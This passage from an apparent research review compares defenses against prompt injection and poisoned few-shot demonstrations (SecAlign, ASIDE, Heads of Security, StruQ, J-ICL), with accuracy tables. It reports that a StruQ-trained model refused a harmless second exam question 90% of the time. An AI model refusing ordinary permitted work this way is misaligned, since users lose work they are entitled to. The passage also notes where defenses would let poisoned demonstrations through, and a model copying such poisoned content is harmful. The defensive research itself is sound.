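In TRACER, the model also has its own solution before it sees the false text, so it can return to that solution. A model given a poisoned demonstration has no earlier solution to return to, because it hasn't tried the problem yet. A developer could copy TRACER's order by having the model answer once without the examples and then compare answers, but this works only for tasks the model can do without examples.

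*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) gives a further reason for caution, because training models on artificial errors did not teach them to correct their own. Critical-CoT's task is easier because the false steps are in the prompt during both training and use. But if the model copies a false step into its answer, it would then have to correct its own error.

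### Does distrust cost few-shot learning?

A model that ignored every demonstration would be immune to poisoned ones, but it couldn't learn from good ones either. Critical-CoT's training data leans toward ignoring demonstrations, because the helper model is told to disregard both the false step and the demonstration itself, and to solve the question from scratch.

Critical-CoT's tests can't show whether training a model to question its examples does harm, because the models hardly need examples for these tasks. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured GPT-OSS-20B at 91.4% on GSM8K with no demonstrations and 95.6% with eight. Critical-CoT's version of the model scored 91.7% on clean questions. The set-ups differ, but a model that had stopped using demonstrations altogether could have scored about the same. Base-9 addition would be a better test, because GPT-3.5 could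 hardly do it without examples.

Defenses against prompt injection show how much a defense can degrade a model's performance on ordinary prompts. SecAlign trains a model to follow the user's instruction and ignore instructions in outside data. ASIDE marks outside data by changing how the model represents it. Shilov and colleagues compared both with their own method, Heads of Security, on prompts that contained no attack or untrusted text.

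| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, one | GSM8K, eight | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.0% | 93.7% | 95.7% | 84.5% | 82.8% |
| with SecAlign | 92.2% | 2.0% | 68.0% | 84.5% | 28.4% |
| with Heads of Security | 92.9% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 85.0% | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.4% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 83.0% | 82.3% |
| with SecAlign | 93.3% | 70.9% | 91.8% | 82.8% | 54.4% |
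| with ASIDE | 91.3% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 83.2% | 74.1% |
| with Heads of Security | 90.5% | 92.3% | 94.6% | 83.2% | 80.0% |

SecAlign caused almost no loss of accuracy when the prompt contained no examples, but with a single worked example, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.7% to 2.0%. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the training data was too narrow, because it consisted of single requests and included no few-shot prompts.

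*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure on prompts containing two harmless MMLU exam questions. After training with a defense called StruQ, a Llama 3 model refused the first question 6.0% of the time and the second 90.0% of the time. Without StruQ training, it refused the second only 4.0% of the time. Attacks in such training data often come late in the prompt, so the model learned to treat late text as suspicious, and in a few-shot prompt the user's own question comes last.

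Heads of Security avoids the loss by changing much less of the model. It adds a small set of learned gates that control how much each attention head reads from untrusted text. When everything in the prompt counts as trusted, as in the table, the gates have almost no effect. For the same reason, they would let through a poisoned demonstration that the system had marked as trusted. The published attacks on it use planted instructions, so they don't show whether the gates would stop a model from copying a false solution marked as untrusted.

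*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to teach both skills. Its benchmark presents a false rule with several examples that follow it. In one case, the rule is that force equals mass times final speed divided by time. The question asks for the actual force on a 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 meters per second in 3 seconds. The false rule gives 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 8.

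The J-ICL training method mixes prompts whose examples show a valid rule with prompts whose examples show a rule that doesn't apply. The model has to give the correct answer in both cases. The table compares J-ICL with two older methods that only teach models to learn from examples.

| Model | Training | Score on learning from valid examples | True answer preferred to the false rule's |
|---|---|---|---|
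| Qwen3 14B | None | 72.3% | 24.1% |
| | MetaICL | 74.0% | 22.3% |
| | Symbol tuning | 77.2% | 8.3% |
| | J-ICL | 78.4% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 64.3% | 20.5% |
| | MetaICL | 68.0% | 4.3% |
| | Symbol tuning | 64.7% | 20.3% |
| | J-ICL | 69.3% | 43.3% |

The last column leaves out responses that match neither answer. The older methods made models better at learning from examples but often much worse at resisting false ones. J-ICL improved both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. However, the trained Qwen model still gave the false rule's answer to 55% of all questions, and a smaller Qwen model gained no resistance. GPT-5.6 Sol did best among six leading models from 2026, preferring the true answer 55.1% of the time.

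These prompts also contain a hint, such as a sentence presenting the rule as the writer's own theory. Li, Liu and colleagues checked that J-ICL had not simply taught one model to reject anything private. When the prompt stated that a rule applied, calling it private instead of official left 96.8% of the answers unchanged. But a poisoned demonstration contains no such hint. A provenance label could supply one if the developer trained the model on labeled examples of both kinds and the attacker couldn't change the labels.
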